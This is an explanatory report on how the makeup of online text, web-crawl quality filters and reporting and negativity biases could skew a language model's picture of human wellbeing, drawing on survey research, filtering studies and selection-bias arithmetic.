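# How the skew of online data could distort a model's picture of human wellbeing

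## What wellbeing surveys measure and how language models learn from text

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the public web, to produce text. People ask such models for advice about jobs, marriages and moods, and researchers have begun to use them as stand-ins for survey respondents. Both uses depend on the model having a fair picture of how people's lives go and what makes them better or worse. Most of that picture comes from text, but some people write a great deal and others nothing, most events are never written about, and the companies that assemble training collections discard much of the writing. This could skew the model's picture of wellbeing (how well a person's life goes for them). The picture could be too negative, because people go online to complain and look for help, or too positive, because they also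 go there to show their best side.

### Measures of wellbeing

The standard for checking a model's picture of human wellbeing is nearly always self-report, meaning people's own answers to questions about their state. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, and its guidance for national statistical offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), distinguishes three things worth asking about. Life evaluation is a person's reflective judgement of their life. Affect is what they feel at a particular time. Eudaimonia is their sense that their life has meaning and that they are competent and free to run it.

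The standard question for life evaluation is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered from 0 to 10. The World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries, uses a similar question called the Cantril ladder. Respondents picture a ladder whose top step (10) is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step (0) is the worst, then say which step they are on. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, found an average ladder score of 6.76 among Americans in 2008 and 2009.

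Questions about affect cover a much shorter period. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends asking respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm, sad and so on. Positive and negative feelings have separate scales because a person can feel a lot of both in one day. Yesterday may have been unusual for any one respondent, so the OECD recommends surveying at least 2,000 people, enough for the unusual days to cancel out.

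Researchers can also get closer to the moment. In experience sampling, a device prompts people several times a day to say what they are doing and how they feel; Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used over a million such reports. The day reconstruction method is cheaper. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, give the usual arithmetic. Net affect in an episode is the average rating of the positive feelings minus the average rating of the negative ones, and the score for the day is

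A = h₁A₁ + h₂A₂ + …

where each A on the right is the net affect of one episode and each h is that episode's share of waking time. Someone who spends half the waking day at work with a net affect of 1 and the other half at home with a net affect of 5 scores 3.

Nearly everybody is sad on some days, and symptom scales are meant to identify people whose distress lasts. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, lists nine problems such as low mood, poor sleep and lack of interest. Respondents rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The PHQ-8 drops the item on self-harm and has a maximum score of 24. In the US health survey data that *The Average Patient* (2026) uses, most people score near the bottom of the PHQ-9 and a minority score much higher. The mean is 3.32, the standard deviation is 4.34, and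 9.33 per cent of people reach 10, the usual cut-off for probable depression.

One person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and unemployment is the best-known example. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2020) compared 3,389 employed and 123 unemployed people in Britain who had rated their enjoyment of every activity over two days. The unemployed averaged 6.23 on life satisfaction and the employed 7.63, a very large gap by the standards of this field. But the unemployed had slightly higher average enjoyment across the day, on a scale from 1 to 7: 5.47 against 5.29. The employed spent much of the week working and commuting, which they rated at 4.64 and 4.54, while the unemployed had more time for activities that both groups enjoy more. At weekends the two groups scored the same. Because the sample included only 123 unemployed people and the difference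 in enjoyment vanished after controlling for income, it is safer to conclude only that the unemployed did not feel worse from hour to hour. Hoang and Knabe also cite American diary studies that found otherwise, with the unemployed sadder over the whole day.

Based on similar German results, Knabe and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of question draw attention to different things. When people judge their life as a whole, they compare it with other people's lives and with an idea of what a life should contain, which includes a job. The other kind of question asks how people feel during activities such as watching television, when few of them make these comparisons.

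Kahneman and Deaton found the same looseness in 450,000 American interviews, where no measure of yesterday's feelings correlated with the ladder at more than 0.31. A day spent without company went with a loss of positive feeling about seven times as large as the gain from a roughly fourfold rise in income. On the ladder, the loss from the solitary day was smaller than the gain from the money. (Part of that contrast comes from timing, as the questions on company and on feelings both concerned yesterday.)

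They also reported that daily feelings stop improving above about $75,000 a year. Later work has mostly overturned this finding. Killingsworth found no such ceiling, and a joint reanalysis of his data, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), found the flattening only among the least happy fifth of people. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, links national income to both everyday feelings and life satisfaction, and suggests that cruder questions about feelings had hidden the connection. The dispute matters for language models because text written between 2010 and 2021 could contain the $75,000 ceiling but not its correction.

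The OECD also says that statistical offices should collect answers to wellbeing questions only from the person concerned, not from a proxy such as a spouse. A language model's estimate of a stranger's satisfaction is also a proxy answer.

### Pretraining and post-training

What the model has instead of acquaintance is text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of a single exercise that the developer's computers repeat an enormous number of times. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Formally, it reduces the average of

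−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

over the whole collection. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. The product of this stage is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which continuations occur in the collection. It doesn't depend on whether a passage is true or how many people have lives like the one it describes. Suppose that 900 people in a town have an ordinary day and 100 have a bad one. If 1 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second post about it, there will be 9 posts about ordinary days and 20 about bad ones. A model trained on those 29 posts will learn that 69 per cent of posts about the day describe a bad one. That figure is correct for the posts, but it is about seven times the share of people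 in the town who had a bad day, which was 10 per cent.

Besides diaries and other personal posts, the web contains news reports of Gallup polls, health statistics, psychology textbooks and papers like those above. A model can learn from one of these sources that Americans' average score on the ladder was 6.76. Whether the posts or the statistics influence a given answer more depends on how the model turns text into estimates, and the training objective alone does not determine this.

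Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, then on comparisons in which people, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two answers. This makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining but changes much of what users see. If the raters prefer hopeful answers, the assistant will become more hopeful, regardless of what the base model learned about how lives tend to go. If they prefer answers that take every sign of distress seriously, the assistant may start to find distress where there is little.

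### From experience to answer

Between a life and a model's statement about lives like it there are, then, several steps, and something can go wrong at each.

| Step | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| Writing | The people who write differ from those who do not, and they write about some days and feelings far more than others. |
| Collection and filtering | Web crawlers miss private messages and conversation, and the filters that select "good" pages may remove some groups' writing more than others'. |
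| Training | Pretraining gives most weight to what recurs most often in the text, and post-training favours answers that raters like. |
| Answer | The wording of the question, or an instruction to play a certain kind of person, can bring out a stereotype. |

Selection bias and reporting bias cover most of the first two rows. Selection bias is error caused by differences between the people one observes and the people one does not. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

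A technical note in *The Average Patient* shows by accident how strong such effects can be. The US health survey records the answer "not at all" as zero. When the pandas software library reads the survey's files, it turns that zero into a tiny positive number, which a validity check will reject unless the analyst repairs it first. Without the repair, everyone who reported being free of even one of the nine symptoms drops out. The remaining 444 respondents have a mean PHQ-9 score of 18.5, while the true population mean is 3.32. All 444 answered honestly, so the distortion comes entirely from the people who were dropped. Online writing is a far less extreme filter, but it distorts in the same way wherever people with no trouble stay quiet.

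Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) make a serious case in *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* that biases of this sort are manageable. They acknowledge that social media users are unrepresentative, that a few accounts produce most of the content and that people manage how they come across. But they point out that a statistical model trained to predict survey results from a region's posts learns to disregard language that only serves self-presentation, and that its predictions correlate with surveys at above 0.60 on data outside its training set. This is a good argument for the systems they describe, because those are trained to match survey results. In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the text itself, and survey results enter only as more text.

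### Three claims and the evidence for them

Discussions of this subject tend to treat three claims as one: that online text is skewed, that language models misjudge wellbeing, and that the skew causes the misjudgement. The third claim can be true only if the first two are, and establishing it also takes much more evidence.

Showing that text is skewed requires comparing it with an independent measure of the same population. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses across 1,208 US counties. This comparison can show whether counties with more cheerful tweets have more contented people, but not whether Twitter as a whole is gloomier than people's lives, because a correlation stays the same if every county's tweets become gloomier by the same amount. Testing that would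 require measuring writing and experience on a common scale, which is much harder.

Researchers can test whether models err about wellbeing without examining the training text, by putting the same questions to a model and to people and comparing the answers. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) did this with data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. But surveys have weaknesses of their own, and their results become dated. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compares answers that models gave in 2025 with American PHQ-8 scores from 2005 to 2018, and notes that depression rose during those years and again after 2020. Some of the models' apparent overestimate of depression could therefore reflect higher rates in the later population.

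Ideally, researchers would test whether skewed training text causes a model's errors about wellbeing by training two models that differ only in their text, with one collection containing more of the writing that is usually missing, and checking whether the errors shrink. Because pretraining a large model is so expensive, they will more often have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether errors are largest for the populations about whom least is written, or whether a base model already makes the errors before post-training. Neither finding would rule out other explanations. For instance, countries with little online text also tend to be poorer, and a model may misjudge poor countries for reasons unrelated to the volume of text.

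### Errors of level, spread and cause

A model can also be wrong about wellbeing in several ways, and Hoang and Knabe's British figures illustrate them. The true averages for life satisfaction were 7.63 among the employed and 6.23 among the unemployed.

If a model estimates 6.63 and 5.23 for the two groups, it makes an error of level, because both estimates are one point too low but the 1.4-point gap between them is correct. This would mislead a user about how people are doing, but not about whether unemployment matters. Researchers often summarize a model's errors with the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and actual values, whether the prediction is too high or too low. The mean absolute error here is 1.0, but it would also be 1.0 if the model placed half the population a point too high and the other half a point too low, so the figure alone does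 not identify an error of level.

If the estimates are instead 7.6 and 7.3, the average over the whole sample hardly changes, because the employed far outnumber the unemployed, but the gap between the two groups shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.3. This error of spread can also occur within groups. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which simulated respondents (models that answer a survey as a person with stated characteristics) varied less than real ones and showed smaller differences between groups. The OECD advises statistical offices to publish the share of people at 4 or below alongside the mean, and a model with too narrow a spread will miss those people. If it answers 7 or 8 for everyone, its mean will be nearly correct, but it will fail to identify the people in difficulty who score 4 or below.

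A model can estimate the average life satisfaction of employed and unemployed people correctly and still be wrong about why the averages differ. Suppose it gives 7.63 for the employed and 6.23 for the unemployed, and attributes the whole difference to lost pay. In the British sample, the employed had about twice the household income of the unemployed, £2,093 a month against £991 after adjustment for household size. In Hoang and Knabe's regression, an income difference of that size is associated with a difference of roughly 0.23 points in life satisfaction. Among people of equal income, age, education and family situation, unemployment is associated with life satisfaction 0.94 points lower. These are associations, and people who lose their jobs may differ in ways that the survey did not record. Still, the model would predict that fully replacing the lost income makes the unemployed as satisfied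 as the employed, and the data give little reason to expect that. Comparing averages would not reveal this mistake. A researcher would have to vary only the income or only the job in a description of a person and see how much the model's estimate changes.

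## Who writes the text that models are trained on

### People who are offline or silent

About a quarter of humanity has no direct part in writing the web because they don't use the internet. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world, are online and 2 billion are not. The gap is largest by income, with 93 per cent of people online in high-income countries against 32 per cent in low-income countries. The gaps by place, age and sex are smaller. Internet use is 82 per cent among urban residents against 63 per cent among rural ones, 86 per cent among people aged 15 to 24 against 74 per cent among everyone else, and 79 per cent among men against 74 per cent among women.

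The people who write online are a smaller group than these figures suggest. Training data includes text from earlier years, when fewer people were online, and someone who only watches videos still counts as an internet user. Cost also limits use. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of national income per head, about five times the world median of 1.2 per cent.

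Average life satisfaction is generally lower in poor countries, where a smaller share of people is online. This gap in access would, on its own, make the online population look more contented than humanity as a whole, whereas the usual worry is that the web is too gloomy.

A small share of the people online do most of the writing. *Census of Twitter users* (2022), a study of South Korean accounts, found that 10 per cent of users posted 80 per cent of the content, while more than half posted almost nothing. Political writing is even more concentrated. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, quoted in the Birchtree blog post *It's just a slice*, estimates that a tenth of users produce roughly 97 per cent of political tweets. *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) argues that the norms visible on social media are often more extreme than those offline, and that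 readers form a false idea of what other people think.

Online health communities, which are closer to the subject of wellbeing than politics is, show the same pattern. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (2014) grouped the members of four such communities by how much they posted. The most active 1 per cent wrote 73.6 per cent of the posts, the next 9 per cent wrote 24.7 per cent, and the remaining 90 per cent wrote 1.7 per cent. A model that learned about illness from these networks would have learned mostly from about 640 of their roughly 64,000 members.

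Participation can be more even in small groups with a strong common interest. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* (2019) looked at a group of 774 people affected by a rare side effect of a vaccine and found that about 60 per cent had posted or commented. However, ten members had started 42 per cent of the discussions.

In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) studied how people who post differ from people who only read. They placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks while answering weekly surveys. Participants who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were the most likely to post nothing, but among those who did post, participants with this view posted more. Two people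 with the same low opinion of a discussion could therefore behave very differently, one posting often and the other never, and the text would include only the first person's contributions. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, the most prolific participants also tended to be men with a strong interest in politics.

Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, call the general pattern a gap between production and consumption, and describe it as consistent across platforms, periods and cultures. They worry that citizens and researchers read the visible posts and draw wrong conclusions about everyone else. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, reports that one of the team's remedies is for platforms to show how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, so that the silent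 majority is counted too. Training collections contain the post but seldom record how many people read it.

Concentration makes the text misleading about wellbeing when how much people write is related to their wellbeing. If the heaviest writers were as happy as everybody else, their posts would still come from people with a representative level of wellbeing. None of these studies measured whether wellbeing and the amount people write are related.

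### The people whom psychologists study

People who never post can still appear in training data if somebody else writes about them. Psychologists write about other people, but for most of the field's history they have studied people close at hand. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 per cent of research participants came from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12 per cent of the world's population. They called such populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

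A narrow sample can mislead because people in different societies often respond differently. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan reviewed experiments run in many societies, on subjects from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning, and repeatedly found participants from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies at one end of the range. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. American students were among the most susceptible of the groups tested, while San foragers from the Kalahari were barely susceptible at all. If populations differ even in how they see lines, a textbook claim about what makes "people" happy may hold only for the students who were studied.

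Wellbeing research covers more of the world than most of psychology does, because the polls behind the World Happiness Report reach most countries. Studies of how people feel during the day cover fewer. Killingsworth's million reports came from the United States, and the diary studies of the unemployed came from Britain, Germany and America. A model's training data will therefore contain little research on how an ordinary day feels to people in much of the world.

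In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Mona Xue and colleagues repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and compared its answers with those of people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and culturally similar countries. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

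English-language web text could explain this result, but there are other possible explanations. An American company post-trained the model, which could have introduced American habits. The model also dates from 2023, and the survey asked about values, so the result doesn't show how well current models predict life satisfaction in each country.

### Websites and their owners

Most pretraining text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Open projects usually get it from Common Crawl, a free public archive. The people who wrote the pages had other readers in mind, and many do not know that developers use their writing, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

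Web pages rarely state who wrote them, which makes the population of authors hard to describe. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *AboutMe* by searching 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English-language websites with a page on which the owners describe themselves. They paired each of these pages with another chosen at random from the same site, which gave them 10.3 million websites. A classifier separated organisations from individuals by features such as the use of "we" or "I". About three quarters of the sites, 7.7 million, belonged to organisations.

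The 2.6 million individuals were also an unusual group. Lucy and colleagues trained a second program to pick out the roles that people claimed, such as "designer" or "mother". The largest family of occupations was arts, design, entertainment, sport and media, with 1.1 million sites. The family that includes therapists, pastors and social workers came third, with 452,000. Most of the sites that mentioned a place were American or British. People with an "about me" page usually have something to promote, so these figures describe people with such pages better than they describe people who post on forums.

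Counting text gives a different impression from counting websites. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a Common Crawl collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, using small classifiers trained on a large language model's labels for sample pages. Personal blogs made up 22.9 per cent of the collection, more than any other format. Product pages made up 11.5 per cent, news articles 9.0 per cent, and comment sections and discussion forums 8.3 per cent. Writing by private individuals makes up roughly 35 per cent if it includes blogs, comments and discussion forums, personal profile pages, user reviews and question-and-answer forums.

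The two results are compatible because a company's website may have a few short pages while a blogger's has hundreds of long ones. So although organisations own most sites, models are still trained on a great deal of first-person writing by people who like to write at length.

### What the filters remove

Developers filter the pages that crawlers collect before training on them, because much of the text is menus, advertising and gibberish. These quality filters are rules or classifiers that select which pages to keep. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt ten filters from published descriptions and ran each on random pages from the websites they studied, to see whose writing the filters would remove.

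One was the set of rules that Google DeepMind had used for its Gopher model. These rules pay no attention to meaning. They discard a page if it is too short or too long, repeats itself, has too many symbols or lacks common English words such as "the" and "with". Overall they removed 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages and 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages. The rates differed a good deal by occupation:

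| Role that the site's owner claimed | Pages that the Gopher rules removed |
|---|---|
| Counsellor | 16% |
| Hypnotherapist | 16% |
| Psychotherapist | 17% |
| Illustrator | 38% |
| Production designer | 40% |
| Jewellery designer | 42% |

Counsellors and psychotherapists were among the groups that lost the smallest share of their pages, probably because they explain themselves in full paragraphs, while designers show pictures with short captions. This matters for wellbeing because a counsellor's website is likely to dwell on the troubles that bring clients in, such as anxiety, grief and failing marriages. Lucy and colleagues did not measure the emotional content of the pages, so this is only a reasonable guess. The effect is also modest. If individuals keep 74 per cent of their pages on average and counsellors keep 84 per cent, the rules raise the counsellors' share of individuals' writing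 by about 13 per cent.

Other filters in the study were classifiers. To build one, a developer chooses a collection of text that counts as good, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to, and trains a program to tell it from random web pages. The program then scores new pages by how closely they resemble the good collection. Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, so a filter with no leaning would have removed about 10 per cent from every group. The classifier trained on Wikipedia removed about 20 per cent of pages from people who called themselves "momma" or "mama". One trained on pages that Wikipedia cites removed 21 per cent from a cluster of sites about everyday blogging. News sites did well under the classifiers that relied on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia, and people in less prestigious occupations did slightly worse under all the filters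 that scored resemblance to a reference collection.

Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more readily than individuals', even when Lucy and colleagues compared sites on the same topic. These results therefore do not show that filtering systematically excludes ordinary people. The Gopher rules removed only 19 per cent of pages from the everyday blogs, one of the lowest rates for any topic. What gets removed depends heavily on which filter a developer chooses.

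Geography mattered most in the filters that check whether a page is in English. One such filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, although every page in the study had already passed a first test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and in other cases the filter misclassified the names of people, places and products as foreign text. Lucy and colleagues found that Asian pages still scored lower after controlling for topic and length. But they found no significant relation between a country's wealth and its pages' scores, so filtering does not simply repeat the gap in internet access.

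### Newer filters and the meaning of quality

Current pipelines still apply rules like Gopher's first and then remove duplicates. After that, a classifier may select a small part of what is left. Earlier classifiers looked for pages that resembled encyclopedia articles or popular links. Wettig and colleagues examined two newer ones that open projects use. FineWeb-Edu imitates a large language model's ratings of web pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

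Wettig and colleagues used each filter to select about 30 billion of their 200 billion tokens, then compared each selection with the starting collection, which had already been cleaned using rules. The figures are percentages of all text.

| Format or topic | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
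| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Health (any format) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Social life (any format) | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The last two rows matter most for wellbeing. "Social life" covers family, friends, relationships and community. "Health" covers medicine, mental health, general wellness, nutrition and the care of animals. The collection had about 1.4 times as much text on health as on social life before filtering, and eleven times as much after the FineWeb-Edu filter. Kahneman and Deaton found that company is one of the strongest correlates of a good day, and this filter removes most of the writing about it. The health writing it favors may well be more accurate, since a medical article is a better guide to depression than a forum post. But such articles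 describe conditions and contain less about how the rest of life goes.

DCLM-fasttext has almost the opposite effect on personal writing. It raises the share of comment sections by half, raises the share of blogs slightly and leaves the share of text about social life nearly unchanged. Modern filtering can therefore make training text more or less personal, depending on which filter the developer used.

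Developers accept these side effects because filtering raises average test scores. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on each selection and gave them nine standard tests. The average score was 51.6 per cent without a quality filter, 54.2 with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1 with DCLM-fasttext. On one of the nine, Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 47.9 and the unfiltered model 49.9. A two-point difference between small models is weak evidence, but a lower score is what one would expect from the loss of text on social life.

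The same study shows how much "quality" depends on the test. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict the best mixture for a given benchmark. For MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, the predicted best mixture contained 0.1 per cent social life and 26.3 per cent science and technology. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene, it contained 6.1 per cent social life, more than that topic's natural share. A developer who cares mainly about exam results therefore has reason to discard nearly everything people write about their families and friends.

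It is hard to say how well this describes the leading commercial models, because their developers publish little about their filters and combine several steps that researchers have mostly tested one at a time.

### African American Language in training collections

A filter can also remove people's writing because of how they write. African American Language is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, and many but not all Black Americans use it. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives regularly. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to search 12 open training collections for it and found very little. The share was 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.007 per cent in the original RedPajama. In the study's baseline, the collection that the FineWeb-Edu filter produces, it was 0.0009 per cent,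 or nine documents in a million.

They then ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the mainstream English that they associate with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

The true share of African American Language may be even lower than these percentages. Deas and colleagues note that the classifier was built from tweets and may work less well on other writing. When three native speakers checked a sample of the documents it had picked out of C4, a widely used collection, they often saw no features of African American Language, and many of the documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The percentages also don't measure how well Black Americans themselves are represented, because many of them write online in mainstream English and those pages aren't counted.

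The text that does survive gives an odd picture of the speakers. The three readers judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they found such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and some were advertisements in which companies imitated the style. Between 12 and 15 per cent of the documents the classifier identified shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics. A model could be trained on a good deal of such "African American" text and learn almost nothing about how its supposed authors spend their evenings or what worries them.

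Less strict filters would only partly solve this. When Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, 11 were more likely to keep transcripts of recorded conversations than song lyrics or tweets. But few such transcripts exist online. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

### How a slight imbalance outweighs a large sample

It is tempting to think that so much text must average out to something close to the truth. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data* (2018) why it need not. Suppose that everyone in a country has some level of life satisfaction, and that only some of them write. The average among the writers differs from the average among everybody by

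error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population who write, σ is the standard deviation of life satisfaction (how widely people differ in it), and ρ is the correlation between a person's life satisfaction and whether they write. The correlation is zero if happy and unhappy people are equally likely to write.

The formula is exact, as its derivation shows. Each person gets a 1 if they write and a 0 if they do not. The gap between the writers' average life satisfaction and everyone's equals the covariance between that number and life satisfaction, divided by f, the share of people who write. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of these 1s and 0s is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives Meng's result.

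Some illustrative numbers make the point; they are not measurements of the web. Let a tenth of people write (f = 0.10), let life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, and let the correlation be 0.05, so weak that nobody would notice it in daily life. Then

error = 0.05 × √(0.90 / 0.10) × 2 = 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.3

If the true average is 7.0, the writers average 7.3, or 6.7 if the correlation is −0.05. An error of 0.3 is about a fifth of the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people in Hoang and Knabe's British sample.

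The formula does not include the number of writers. In a country of 60 million people, this calculation would rest on six million of them. Even if we knew exactly how satisfied each of those writers was, the estimate would be only about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of 44 people. The typical error of a random sample of n people is σ/√n, which is 0.3 when n is about 44.

Unequal posting makes this worse. The formula above counts every writer once, but in a training collection a person who writes a thousand posts counts a thousand times. To allow for that, one can replace √((1 − f) / f) with the standard deviation of the amount people write divided by its mean. In the four health networks, where 1 per cent of members wrote 73.6 per cent of the posts, that ratio is about 7.3, even assuming that everyone within each of the three groups wrote the same amount. With the same illustrative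 correlation of 0.05, now between satisfaction and the amount written, the error rises from 0.3 to about 0.7 points, and the equivalent random sample shrinks from 44 people to about seven.

The correlation between writing online and life satisfaction could be positive or negative. Poverty keeps some of the least satisfied people offline, which makes it more positive, while distress may drive others to write, which makes it more negative. These effects could partly cancel out in one country but not in another. Collecting twice as many posts from each of the six million writers would leave the error at 0.3. If the share of people who write doubled to a fifth and the correlation stayed at 0.05, the error would fall to 0.2.

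## Which feelings and events people write about

Even if the people who write online were representative of humanity, their writing would be a skewed record of their lives, because nobody writes everything down. People mention what surprised or hurt them, what they are proud of and what they have to sell. How often something happens has much less effect on whether they mention it.

### Why ordinary events go unmentioned

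In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 and showed how large reporting bias can be. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times, although hugs are far more common than murders. "Was late" occurred fifteen times as often as "was on time".

Nobody keeps statistics on hugs, but for accidents Gordon and Van Durme could set the text beside official American figures for 2006:

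| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other countries and years, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows. By that comparison, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

Part of the explanation is that speakers leave out what their listeners can work out for themselves, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. They don't mention that a man they met has two legs, for example. Speakers also favour what people value or find interesting, so a report on a forest fire will give the number of people killed and houses burnt, but not the number of chipmunks killed. For the same reasons, people write almost nothing about a year of marriage in which nothing goes wrong, while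 a divorce can fill a long forum thread.

Reporting bias can also favour good events. In the same web text, "won the race" was more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Web text overrepresents notable events, good and bad, relative to uneventful time. This is a particular problem for estimating affect from text. The day reconstruction method weights each episode by how long it lasts, and much of a typical day goes on commuting, cooking and watching television, which few people describe.

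Text about unusual experiences can still imply what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I hadn't slept in days" is worth saying only because people normally sleep every day. Similarly, someone who writes "I haven't felt this low in years" implies that they usually feel better. A program that draws such inferences could learn a good deal about ordinary life, but it couldn't tell from these sentences how many people have felt fine for years and written nothing.

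### Readers' appetite for bad news

Misfortune also attracts readers, which gives professional writers a further reason to dwell on it. Upworthy, an American website known for viral stories, used to test its headlines by randomly showing visitors different versions for the same story. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million showings. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline with a standard dictionary and estimated how the wording affected the share of viewers who clicked.

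In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, while each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. Each experiment compared headlines for the same story, so differences between the events themselves cannot explain the result.

One more negative word would raise the average click rate only slightly, from 1.39 per cent to about 1.42 per cent. Still, an editor who always publishes the version with the most clicks could end up with a noticeably more negative site. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) also found that negative headlines and headlines that mentioned social groups drew more readers. But they used the same Upworthy archive, so their study does little to show that the effect holds elsewhere.

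Better evidence on that point comes from *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019), an experiment in 17 countries on six continents. Roughly 1,100 people watched seven BBC World News stories in random order while finger sensors recorded their skin conductance and pulse. On average, negative stories produced stronger physical reactions. But the University of Michigan, where Soroka worked, notes that the difference was not statistically significant in every country and that reactions varied a great deal between individuals. The researchers concluded that good news has a large potential audience too.

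Sharing a story usually creates a new post, so what people share matters more for the written record than what they click on. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) tracked 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*. It estimates that negative articles attracted 91 per cent more posts on Facebook and Twitter, after adjusting for other features of the articles. The difference was 98 per cent on Facebook and 34 per cent on Twitter. Counting retweets as well as original tweets raised the Twitter figure to 61 per cent.

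Many of the negative articles people shared were about politics. Negative articles were shared even more when they were mainly about politicians the newspaper's readers would tend to oppose, which fits other evidence that anger at opponents drives sharing. Articles about family and home were also shared more when they were negative, while the results for sport were mixed.

Earlier research is less consistent. Watson and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity, and an American study in which positive *New York Times* articles were more likely to make the "most emailed" list. People may prefer to send cheerful stories to their friends and alarming ones to the public. If so, the alarming ones are more likely to end up in training data, because crawlers cannot access private email.

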